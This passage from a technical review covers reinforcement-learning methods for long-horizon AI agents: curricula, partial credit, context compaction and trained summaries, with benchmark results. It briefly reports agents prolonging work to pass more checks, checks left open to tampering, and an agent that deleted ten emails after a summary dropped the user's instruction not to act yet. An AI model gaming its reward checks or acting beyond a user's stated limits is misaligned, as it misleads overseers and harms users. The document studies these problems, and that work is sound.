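A curriculum can also keep the task fixed and gradually allow longer attempts. *AgentGym-RL* compares limits on how many turns a search agent can take. With a limit of 10 turns, the agent could explore more, but training often collapsed as it repeated itself. A limit of 5 turns kept training stable but capped the results, because some questions take more searching. The paper introduces ScalingInter-RL, which starts with a low limit and raises it in steps. In the training curves, this method ended with higher rewards than either fixed limit.

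This method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the search questions from 18.8% to 38.2%, above that of an untrained model ten times its size. Every attempt began at the start of the task and earned its reward at the end, so the model trained on the whole task throughout. The low limit early in training meant that only quicker solutions could succeed. *KLong*'s growing time limits apply the same idea to much longer tasks.

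The best limit on the length of attempts depends on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a limit of 50 exchanges helped on AppWorld, whose tasks often involve several apps, but destabilized training on the Berkeley function-calling test. Its method adjusts the limit during training. In one AppWorld experiment, the agent reached a 50% success rate with 28% fewer tokens.

Long examples can also teach an agent to carry on for too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on transcripts of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest transcripts, at 16K, was the best at recovering when a task went wrong. But on easier tasks, it often produced a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. On one text-editing task, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts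 and averaged 23 rounds per attempt, while an agent trained on transcripts half as long succeeded in 5 of 8 and averaged 13. The difference in successes could be chance, but the extra rounds fit a broader pattern, since the 16K agent also took longer on tasks it completed.

### Credit for an unfinished task

Partial credit leaves the task at full length and lets the agent learn from failures. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, generate such credit automatically, without human-written tasks:

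1. A model called the proposer explores a simulated environment and decides on a task.
2. It carries out the task itself and saves a snapshot of the environment after each subtask and at the end.
3. A second model, the solver, attempts the task without seeing the snapshots.
4. The solver earns 1 point if it ends in the final saved state. Otherwise, it earns the share of subtask snapshots that it matched along the way.

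Even when every attempt in a group fails, partial credit gives GRPO a training signal unless all the attempts completed the same number of subtasks. Liu and colleagues give the probability of such a tie as the sum of q_j^G over all values of j, where G is the number of attempts and q_j is the probability that a failed attempt completes exactly j subtasks. If 90% of failed attempts complete one subtask and 10% complete two, a group of eight failures will tie 43% of the time, so more than half of these groups still provide a signal.

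The gain in usable data can be large when success is rare. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that its method could train on about 95% of attempts, compared with about 0.2% under a sparse outcome reward.

Explorer-Zero, a 30-billion-parameter agent from Liu and colleagues, completed 59.7% of AppWorld tasks after training only on generated tasks. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.7%. The best competing method without human-written tasks scored almost 8 points below Explorer-Zero, but it also generated its tasks differently, so the gap doesn't measure the value of partial credit alone.

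The scoring rule can fail to penalize incoherence. A solver that reaches every subtask snapshot but ends in the wrong final state earns the full point, as if it had succeeded. It also keeps its credit for a subtask if it later undoes the work. In the running example, with one checkpoint for saving the test file and another for training the model, an agent could earn full credit and then evaluate the model on the wrong rows. A developer could prevent this by capping the score of failed attempts below 1, or by adding a checkpoint that compares the evaluated rows with the saved file.

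### Starting in the middle

Developers can also shorten an attempt by starting it partway through the task. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) explicitly includes the starting workspace in its definition of an agent task, and that workspace may already contain files, evidence and artifacts from earlier work. A developer can therefore start an exercise at stage 3 of the running example, with the original data, the splitting script and the saved test file in place. Replaying the exercise exactly may require preserving tool versions and random seeds as well as files. The final check can examine the starting workspace and the record of the agent's actions, so it could establish which rows the agent used.

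The best direct comparison of starting points comes from robotics. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, trained a robot to package a phone, a task with four stages. The robot practiced inside a learned video model that predicts what its cameras would show after each movement. Zhou and colleagues varied where the practice attempts began and how they earned rewards:

| Starting point of practice attempts | Reward | Success on the whole task |
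|---|---|---|
| No practice (imitation only) | None | 30% |
| Beginning of the task | One for the whole attempt | 50% |
| Beginning of the task | One for each stage | 55% |
| Beginning of a stage, with all stages equally common | One for each stage | 75% |
| Beginning of a stage, weighted by how often the robot arrives there | One for each stage | 20% |

The best policy came from short attempts at single stages, and adding stage rewards to full-length attempts made little difference. The percentages are consistent with 20 trials per method. If there were 20, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the difference between 75% and 55%, which could easily be chance, and about 0.001 for the difference between 75% and 20%.

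The coverage bound helps explain the last two rows. A correct run passes through each of the four stages once, so matched coverage means practicing them equally often. A robot that often fails early rarely reaches the last stage, so practicing each stage in proportion to how often the robot reaches it gives the last stage the least training.

Full-length attempts had a disadvantage in this experiment that they wouldn't have in a software environment. The video model's prediction errors build up over time, so the later part of a long attempt may show events that could never happen. Starting at a later stage avoids most of that error. A software agent works with real files and program output, so its practice doesn't become less realistic as the attempt goes on.

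Stage rewards can also miss errors that only matter in a later stage. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot can pick a dropped object back up with a secure grip, but in an orientation that prevents it from putting the object down properly later. A reward for the grasp alone would count this as a success. The paper's action model learns from demonstrations of long household activities and has the complete instruction throughout. On 50 simulated tasks from the 2026 edition of the BEHAVIOR benchmark, versions specialized for particular tasks scored 0.576. The winner of the 2025 competition, which relied on explicit rules for moving between stages, had scored 0.261.

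Those scores come from different editions of the benchmark and from models with different training, so they can't show that long demonstrations caused the improvement. The method also learns by imitation, so it doesn't have to find a first success on its own. Even this system benefited from training aimed at particular steps. While making coffee, the robot often failed at two steps that involved the filter. Adding a component that uses the history of the failed attempt raised recovery from 14% to 94% at one of these steps and from 8% to 82% at the other.

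### What an exercise has to include

The experiments show that not every rollout has to run from start to finish under one final score. Training on chains of four problems produced most of the model's improvement on chains of five, and the robot did best after practicing one stage at a time. The experiments give much more support to the claim that training must cover the connections between stages. In *h1*, training on single problems barely improved performance on pairs, and in the table tasks the model failed in states that its training had left out. The robot's stage-by-stage practice is compatible with this claim because it started each stage from the kinds of states in which that stage really begins.

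To cover the connection between two stages, training has to start the later stage from the earlier stage's actual output and base part of the earlier stage's reward on what happens next. An exercise that starts just before the data split and ends with a check on the evaluated rows would do both for the test file. It could use a tiny model that trains in seconds and leave out the report.

Full runs are still useful for finding connections between stages that nobody thought to include in the shorter exercises, and for collecting starting states for those exercises. An agent could train mostly on the exercises and attempt the whole task only often enough to show what they leave out.

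## Learning what to carry past the context limit

One connection between stages is hard to reproduce in a short exercise because it appears only when a task exceeds the context window and a summary replaces the history. The agent then loses anything the summary omits, unless it can find the information on disk or work it out again.

There is no obvious way to score a summary by itself. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) models compaction as a game in which the agent must answer a question from a message of limited length that the model wrote before anyone knew the question. A developer could reward summaries for including details such as file paths and error messages, but Li, Hou and colleagues chose not to in *CompactionRL* (2026), because a list of such details may not match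 what the rest of the task requires.

A summary can instead be scored by how the rest of the task turns out. If attempts with one kind of summary succeed more often, a reward for the final result will favor that kind, even if nobody can say in advance what makes it better. To measure how much success depends on the summary, Li and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The success rate on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

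### Cursor's self-summarization

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, trains its Composer models to write their own summaries. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced the method in February 2026, and Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explained it a month later. A training attempt goes as follows:

1. The model works until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens.
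2. The harness inserts a request to summarize the context.
3. The model reasons about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. The harness restarts the model with the summary, the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. The model returns to step 1.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), training applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. Cursor weights attempts as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, every token in a successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in a failed one gets −0.25. An attempt with two restarts contains three stretches of work and two summaries, and all five get the same weight. The final reward therefore trains the model both to choose what to write down and to work from what it wrote.

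Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned prompt that was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. Summaries from that prompt averaged more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. They report that the trained model's summaries cut the error from compaction by 50%. The developer measured these figures itself, on its own benchmark.

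The scores themselves differ by much less than that percentage might suggest. PaperAgent, in *How Cursor’s Composer 2 Leverages Self‑Summarization and RL for Long‑Horizon Tasks*, gives the numbers from Cursor's chart, and Ullah reports the same ones:

| Context size that triggers a summary | Prompted summaries | Trained summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 tokens | 46.7% | 47.9% | 1.2 points |
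| 40,000 tokens | 44.3% | 47.3% | 3.0 points |

Failures fell from 53.3% to 52.1% of tasks in the first test and from 55.7% to 52.7% in the second, which are relative reductions of about 2% and 5%. The 50% must refer to something smaller, presumably the loss compared with an agent that never has to compact. That figure would be exactly right if such an agent solved 49.1% of tasks in the first test and 50.3% in the second. Those scores are plausible, but Cassano and Rush don't state them. Training may well have halved the loss from compaction, but that loss was only a few percentage points to begin with, so the saving in tokens is the more impressive result.

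In one example, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor. It condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000, which ends with a list of file paths. The summary notes that the required image file had never appeared and that the agent had rewritten part of the simulator the user supplied. An agent that restarts from this summary therefore has a record of what it has changed and what is still missing.

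### CompactionRL

Cursor's comparison can't show how much of the gain came from writing better summaries and how much from practice at continuing from them. Li and colleagues separated these two effects. They trained GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air on software tasks, with working contexts of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remained, the model wrote a summary, then continued from that summary and the last two exchanges, which were kept word for word. The model could write up to three summaries per attempt and was rewarded only for solving the task.

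A critic estimates the credit for each token. Each summary and each stretch of work is a separate segment in training, and a simple implementation would place the final reward at the end of every segment. An early summary would then get credit as if it had led directly to success. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the credit in each segment by (γλ)^N, where γλ is slightly below 1 and N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. If γλ is 0.9999 and the model writes 10,000 tokens after a summary, the summary keeps 37% of its credit.

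The table shows success rates when all the models use compaction in the test.

| Training | Flash, SWE-bench Verified | Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Air, SWE-bench Verified | Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no training on summary tokens | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
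| With compaction and training on summary tokens | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training on the summary tokens added 1.5 and 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is three or four tasks out of 200. On Terminal-Bench it added 7.8 and 4.5 points. Practice continuing from summaries accounts for the rest of the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning on SWE-bench Verified (6.3 and 2.0 points), but it didn't help on Terminal-Bench.

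Ordinary reinforcement learning did not reliably prepare the models for a restart. Without compaction, it raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.3% to 52.5%. When both versions were tested with compaction, the trained model scored 48.2%, lower than the model without reinforcement learning. This fits the argument that training within a stage can fail to teach a model to handle the transition between stages, although the same kind of training did improve GLM-4.5-Air's score with compaction.

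Giving summaries the final reward was not enough on its own. SUPO, an earlier GRPO-based method, also does this but brought GLM-4.5-Air to only 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on Terminal-Bench. *CompactionRL* without its correction for distance reached 63.0% and 22.5%. Almost the whole gain disappeared when Li and colleagues stopped weighting all tokens equally, so that short summaries no longer counted in proportion to their length.

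Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 rate summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.52 for *CompactionRL* and 3.30 for the model trained without compaction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42 for the difference. In one failure, the model trained without compaction recorded an old database error as current, although a later test had passed. After the restart, the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed.

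In *CompactionRL*, summaries grew longer during training, whereas Composer's trained summaries are a fifth as long as prompted ones. Composer's reward penalizes long attempts, which may explain part of the difference.

### What developers of larger models report

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. OpenAI reports internal runs of more than 24 hours and a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score of 58.1%, up from 52.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex. But the new model also had an updated base and ran at a higher effort setting. The announcement doesn't explain what the training rewarded or compare the model with a version that lacked the compaction training. It is evidence that OpenAI considered the skill worth training, but not that rewarding the final result produced it.

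Later reports also include few controlled comparisons. Li and colleagues state that *CompactionRL* is part of the training of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, but give no measure of its contribution. According to the report on Composer 2, the model's coherence could clearly be better in many cases. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, on the successor model, describes the final reward as "a noisy signal for where it went wrong" and describes adding written hints at particular points in an attempt.

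### A summary that omits the test file

Suppose the context fills up after stage 2 of the running example. The summary records that the agent has split the data and trained the model and must now evaluate it, but leaves out the path of the saved test file. After the restart, the agent might search the folder and find the file, or it might split the data again.

Suppose also that half of all summaries include the path, that the agent uses the right file 90% of the time when it has the path and 40% of the time when it doesn't, and that everything else goes well in half of the attempts. The success rates are then 45% and 20%, so including the path has an advantage of +0.125. By the same calculation as for saving the file, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 56 attempts. But only attempts in which the context fills between the split and the evaluation are informative. If that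 happens in one attempt out of five, training needs about 280 attempts in total.

Training can correct the omission only if some summaries include the path, the agent then uses it, and the checker detects which rows the agent used. A checker that rewards only the reported accuracy would favor summaries that leave the path out, just as it favors a second split. If the agent always lists the folder after a restart and the file has an obvious name, the summary doesn't need the path, and leaving it out saves space.

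Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a signal that doesn't depend on the final result. They compare the probabilities that the model gives its next tokens after a restart with those it would give if it could still see the original history. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the model would open the saved file with probability 0.9 if it had the full history. If the summary omits the path and the probability falls to 0.2, the divergence D is 1.36. If the summary includes the path and the probability is 0.88, D is 0.002. *RECAP* rewards summaries that keep D low, and also trains the agent to act after a restart as it would have with the full history.

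With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 58.2% to 62.8% on a search benchmark and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with GRPO on the final reward alone. Rewarding the summaries without training the later actions changed the scores by −1.5 and +1.1 points, so most of the gain required both. *FoldAct* (2025) also adds a reward for retaining information. It warns that training can collapse because poor summaries lead to worse attempts, and learning from those attempts makes the next summaries worse.

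### Coherence or better compression

The objective in *RECAP* is compression in a strict sense, since a perfect summary would make the agent act exactly as it would with the full history. If the agent would have split the data again even when it could see the path in the full history, it would make the same mistake with a perfect summary.

In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an example that looks more like coherence. They taught a coding agent by imitation to decide when to summarize, then trained it with reinforcement learning on task success alone. After imitation, the agent noted an unresolved syntax error in one summary but proposed finishing anyway, and the run failed because of that error. After reinforcement learning, the agent's summary of the same task recorded the edits as complete, the agent proposed testing them, and the run succeeded. The first summary already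 included the error, so better compression wouldn't have helped. This is a single task, but reinforcement learning also cut the share of summaries that omitted a next action from 8.2% to 2.2%, and the share that omitted important state from 3.1% to 0.2%, according to a keyword search with spot checks.

Some of what agents learn when trained with compaction evidently doesn't depend on summaries, because part of the gain remains when compaction is turned off. *CompactionRL* raised GLM-4.5-Air's success on SWE-bench Verified by 6.6 points with compaction, and by 2.3 points without it in a context of 160,000 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues made their trained agent skip its summaries, it lost only 1.9 points at their largest budget. Training had raised its success by 9.2 points, though in runs without a budget limit. The gain that remains could come from coherence, but it could also come from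 ordinary coding skill.

A better test would use earlier decisions that don't affect the score. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forced compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of models with very large context windows. But in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it not to act yet. The summary dropped that condition, and the agent deleted ten emails. A reward for the finished product gives a model no incentive to keep such an instruction unless the checker looks for violations.

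In the running example, the user could ask the agent at the start to leave the original data file unchanged, and the checker could ignore whether the agent complies. The experimenter would force a restart before stage 3, ask the agent which file it must not change and why it chose its split, and then observe whether it leaves the file unchanged. The last step is needed because *MemoryArena* showed that agents can recall a fact when asked and still fail to apply it. The experimenter would also have to run the test on the model from before training, and on both models with their full histories.

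If training improves only the retention of details that affect the score, it has taught the model to compress for that score. If the trained model also obeys the unscored instruction more often after a restart, but no more often when it has its full history, it has become better at compressing in general. An improvement in both conditions would be evidence of coherence. In the nearest published result, *CompactionRL*'s summaries were rated 4.00 for how well they preserved the task's requirements, compared with 3.67 for the model trained without compaction. But many of those requirements probably affected whether the final tests passed.

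## Reported gains from long web and software tasks

Most of the experiments described so far used small models or short tasks. Developers have also reported large gains from reinforcement learning on web searches and software projects that take minutes or hours. Like Cursor's results on summaries, these figures mostly come from the developers' own tests. They show that whole-task training can work at that scale. But none of the reports compares the result with an agent trained on the parts separately using the same amount of compute, so they can't show whether training on whole tasks was necessary.

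### Search agents in 2025

OpenAI's deep research agent, released in February 2025, searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes, then writes a report with citations, according to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*. OpenAI announced that it had trained the agent on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python, using the reinforcement learning methods behind its reasoning model o1. The system card, OpenAI's *deep research*, adds that a model graded the responses against known answers for some tasks and rubrics for more open-ended ones. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the product's leads argued for optimizing agents end to end on the task users want done. These accounts don't give a score for the same model before the training, so the size of the gain can't be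 determined from them.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports that its agent rose from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. Moonshot attributes almost all of the gain to end-to-end reinforcement learning. The agent averaged 23 steps per task, and a system that dropped documents it no longer needed let single attempts run past 50 steps.

The reward depended on the final answer, but Moonshot reduced it for the earlier steps. In a correct attempt with T steps, step i received:

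r × γ^(T − i)

Here r is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.98, the first action would receive 0.83r in a 10-step attempt and 0.56r in a 30-step attempt. The discount favors short searches, as Moonshot intended. It also gives the least credit to early actions in long attempts, and cross-stage coherence often depends on those actions.

*Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, from the ICLR 2026 conference, describes ASearcher, a 32-billion-parameter search agent that could take up to 128 actions per training attempt. Its abstract gives only final scores, which rose further when the developers added a tool for summarizing pages and combined the answers from 16 parallel attempts:

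| Test | After training | With the summary tool and 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 58.1 | 71.8 |
| xBench | 51.1 | 75.0 |
| Frames | 74.5 | 83.4 |

The additions raised the xBench score by almost 24 points without further training. A search agent's score can therefore rise substantially without better integration inside a single attempt.

### Software agents in 2026

Software projects test coherence more directly, because code an agent writes early has to work with code it writes hours later. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 to build whole software repositories from written specifications. Yang and colleagues trained T1, the terminal agent discussed earlier. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to add large features to open-source projects.

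| Agent | Length of training attempts | Reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | About 700,000 tokens | Score for the code, finished or not | NL2RepoBench | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| T1 | Up to 300 or more tool calls, but about 21 turns on average late in training | Number of checks passed, divided by 20 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Marathoner | Not reported, but the tasks took a stronger model hours | 1 for passing every test, plus a possible bonus of 0.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 27.3% | 57.2% |

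T1's starting score comes from a model that had already learned from example transcripts, while Marathoner's comes from before any such imitation, so the two scores aren't equivalent. Results may also depend on model size. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, cites a study in which smaller models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards.

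### How QwenGyre handles unfinished and branching work

QwenGyre is the system used to train Qwen 3.8. Each of the run's 48 updates used 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, for a total of about 24,600 attempts over 75 hours. Wang and colleagues compared it with two other ways of dividing processors between making attempts and learning from them, which took 91 and 135 hours and reached similar training scores. This comparison measures the system's speed, and all the setups train on whole tasks.

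Many attempts at such long tasks run out of time. QwenGyre keeps the files as the agent left them and scores them by the task's usual rule, instead of giving all these attempts zero. For the repository tasks, a separate model evaluates the code using independently written tests. The score depends only on the work, with no added penalty for running out of time.

Explorer-Zero gives partial credit for subtasks, and an agent keeps that credit even if it later undoes the work. QwenGyre instead scores the files at the end, so an agent that breaks a finished module while writing the next loses the credit for it. Scoring the final files can penalize incoherence even in an unfinished attempt, provided the tests cover the broken part.

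If the evaluator itself fails, QwenGyre retries until the attempt's overall time budget runs out, and then discards the attempt. In 61.1% of the tasks with complete timing records, the slowest attempt by Qwen 3.8 took at least four hours, and in 38.2% of these tasks it exhausted the overall budget. The data that reached the model therefore probably underrepresent its longest attempts.

The system also has to choose which parts of an attempt to train on. An attempt splits into several histories when the harness compacts the context or hands a subtask to a helper agent. QwenGyre stores these histories as a tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one continuous history that the model saw. It then selects up to five paths per attempt:

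1. It ranks the main agent's paths above the helpers' paths, and work on the task above summaries.
2. Within the highest-ranking group, it draws a path at random, favoring paths with more of the model's own text that training hasn't yet used.
3. It marks the text on that path as used, so that a beginning shared by several paths counts only once, and draws again.

Every selected path gets the same credit, based on the score for the whole attempt. The system averages within each attempt, so attempts with many branches don't count more than attempts with few.

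In the running example, suppose the harness compacts the context after stage 2. One path then contains the data split and training, and another contains the summary and evaluation. If QwenGyre trained on only one path, it might sample the second, and the decision to save the test file would get no credit.

Wang and colleagues tested this choice on a 122-billion-parameter model. Training on one main path per attempt gave lower training scores over 42 updates than training on five. Training on five paths did about as well as training on all paths and cut the computing time for the updates by a quarter. The result fits the idea that the final score has to reach every part of an attempt. But a single path also gives the model less text to learn from, which could lower the scores without affecting coherence.

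### T1's results and failures

T1's reward is based on the number of checks that the finished work passes. Yang and colleagues wanted the reward to reflect the amount of verified work, and they gave harder tasks more checks. Partial progress on a long task can therefore earn more than completing a short one. A failed attempt that passes 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while a complete solution to a task with four checks earns 0.2.

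Reinforcement learning also raised scores on two other tests. The success rate on Terminal-Bench Hard rose from 28.3% to 38.0%, and the average score on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which gives partial credit on 46 tasks, rose from 23.6 to 27.9. Within Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rose from 58% to 78% on tasks of medium difficulty but only from 30% to 33% on hard tasks.

The reported score of 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is probably partly due to luck, because Yang and colleagues tested the model after every tenth update and reported the best result, from update 110. Between updates 20 and 60, the score stayed between 55.1% and 57.3%, which is still well above the starting score.

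Yang and colleagues also describe what went wrong, which few developers do in such detail:

- An earlier run rewarded only complete success. It raised the untrained model from 43.8% to 47.2% but never reached the 49.4% that imitation had achieved. The later runs also used different tasks and a different starting model, so partial credit may not explain the whole difference.
- In the run where faulty summaries led agents to repeat finished work, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the summary was too long for the space available. The average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30.
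- The system launched more attempts than it needed and canceled the slowest. In one measured update, it canceled 48 of 561. Training thus lost some of its longest attempts, and many of T1's remaining failures are on tasks that take hundreds of turns.
- In runs with a smaller model, agents prolonged their work to pass more checks.
- The checks ran inside the environment that the agent controlled, with no protection against tampering during the run. Yang and colleagues relied on removing exploitable tasks beforehand.

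On six tasks that T1 failed, it ran out of time after 164 to 473 turns, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40. GPT-5.6 Sol had larger input and output limits and could reason before acting, which T1 could not. Even so, Yang and colleagues conclude that more turns alone would not fix these failures.

### Marathoner and chains of unrelated tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained Marathoner first on 40,820 successful transcripts from a stronger model, Kimi K3, and then with reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks. Its scores rose on all five tests, for example from 17.9 to 34.7 on NL2RepoBench and from 43.8 to 77.5 on SWE-bench Verified. They don't report scores between the two stages, so the gains could come largely from imitating Kimi K3.

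One part of the experiment helps separate persistence from coherence. Zhang and colleagues made longer tasks by joining five randomly chosen tasks into one. The agent had to finish all five, but each had its own codebase and tests. Adding these chains to a basic version of the training raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 51.3 to 54.8, and on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very hard engineering problems, from 22.7 to 24.9.

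No task in such a chain needs anything that an earlier one produced. If the gain is real, the agent probably learned to keep working after finishing a task, or to keep track of several goals, and had little reason to learn to reuse its own artifacts. The gain on Terminal-Bench is only about three tasks out of 89, so it could also be due to chance.

Marathoner's bonus directly rewards persistence. A language model divides each attempt into phases and looks for especially valuable work, such as repairing an important hidden bug. If it finds any in the second half, the attempt earns an extra 0.5. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of about three points on Terminal-Bench from the bonus. However, the bonus partly works against coherence, because an agent that introduces a bug early and repairs it late may earn 1.5, while one that avoids the bug may earn only 1.

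### Gains from imitating long examples

Similar gains are possible without reinforcement learning. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 transcripts that averaged 52.8 turns. The resulting model, TerminalHorizon-27B, scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 41.6% before fine-tuning.

Zou and colleagues built the tasks so that later work depended on earlier results. They first had an agent attempt a draft of each task to see whether the hard part was already done in the setup. For example, if the agent was supposed to write a function that the environment already contained, they removed the function. They then extended the task with requirements that the original solution couldn't meet and that built on its results or on evidence the agent had found. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced the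 transcripts.

The same method also improved Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the model from which T1 was built. This allows a rough comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Training of the 122-billion-parameter model | Gain |
|---|---|
| T1's first stage, imitation | 5.6 points |
| T1's second stage, reinforcement learning | 14.6 points |
| TerminalHorizon, imitation only | 15.0 points |

T1's imitation stage used transcripts from RST, another collection of terminal tasks. When Zou and colleagues ran their own teacher on a sample of RST tasks, it needed about 11 turns on average, a fifth as many as on their own tasks. So imitating longer work gave the same model almost three times the gain of T1's imitation stage, and about as much as T1's whole reinforcement learning stage. But T1's reinforcement learning started from a higher score, where further gains may be harder, and the two teams used different test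 settings.

The comparison can't establish that length or connected stages caused the difference, because the tasks, the teachers and the selection of transcripts also differed. Zou and colleagues don't include a version of their own data with short transcripts or unconnected stages. Their 27B model also improved on five tests of general reasoning, with its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rising from 86.7% to 93.3%. Cross-stage coherence in terminal work wouldn't obviously help with these problems, so the model may have learned more general habits from its teacher. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from other developers, describes a 35-billion-parameter agent that was also fine-tuned mostly on long transcripts.

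### Separating the training stages

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences avoided some of these uncertainties by training small models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a crafting game in which the agent combines materials into intermediate products, then combines those into a target item. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 or more.

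They first varied the lengths of the examples in pre-training:

| Pre-training examples | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Short, plus 5% of the middle examples | 92.5% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| Short and all middle examples | 98.0% | 87.7% | 1.7% |
| Short, middle, and half of the long examples | 98.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |

A model that had mastered short tasks almost never completed a longer one. Training on just 5% of the long examples raised the share of long tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts from zero to 11.5%. The model learned from those examples by imitation alone, so the result supports the view that training has to include longer combinations of steps, but not that it has to use rewards.

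Men and colleagues then took three models whose pre-training examples differed in quality. Good examples stated the goal, recalled the recipe and worked out what was missing, while poor ones picked materials without a plan. Copies of each model trained with GRPO and an outcome reward, or with distillation, in which the model makes its own attempts and a teacher model guides every token. The table gives average success over all three task lengths:

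| Pre-training examples | Before further training | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Half good | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| One-third good | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

The outcome reward helped only when the model already planned well some of the time. If all the examples showed good planning, training had no better way of planning to favor. When most of them showed poor planning, the model succeeded on long tasks too rarely to provide a signal, and GRPO on short tasks did better than GRPO on long ones. Distillation still worked in that case because it didn't depend on the model's success, but it requires a teacher that already plans well.

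Men and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is suited to strengthening a model's existing general ways of planning, while imitation is better for teaching specific knowledge such as recipes. Checking the results of an earlier stage is arguably a general planning habit. If so, long examples could introduce it and an outcome reward could make it more frequent. The game doesn't test that habit directly, and the models used are far smaller than current agents, so the exact limits may differ in practice.

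### Other explanations for the gains

Whole-task training can raise scores by teaching an agent to use its tools. In *openai releases deep research agent*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that tool access might explain most of deep research's lead on Humanity's Last Exam, since the other models had to answer without tools. Someone pointed out in reply that the training was largely meant to teach tool use. Moonshot AI likewise designed many of Kimi-Researcher's training tasks to be hard to solve without particular tools. Both the comment and the reply are reasonable, but short exercises could also teach an agent when to search.

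Persistence is another candidate, with stronger evidence in the software runs. For example, T1's turns per test task tripled. Zou and colleagues describe a similar change after imitation training. Their agent and the untrained model each had 12 hours to combine several camera views into one three-dimensional scene. The untrained model stopped after 12 minutes because it scored well on a measure it had invented. The trained model kept going, found that its own measure missed parts of the scene, and finished with a score 27% higher. It showed both persistence and attention to the original goal, so counting turns would not separate the two.

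Longer attempts also use more tokens, so a fair comparison would let the starting model use as many. In the same number of turns, T1's starting model could make about three attempts at each task, though it would need some method for choosing among the results. Repeated attempts can matter a lot. Kimi-Researcher answered 26.9% of questions correctly on one attempt and 40.2% correctly at least once in four. The 40.2% is an upper limit on its accuracy with four attempts, because reaching it would require choosing a correct answer every time there was one.

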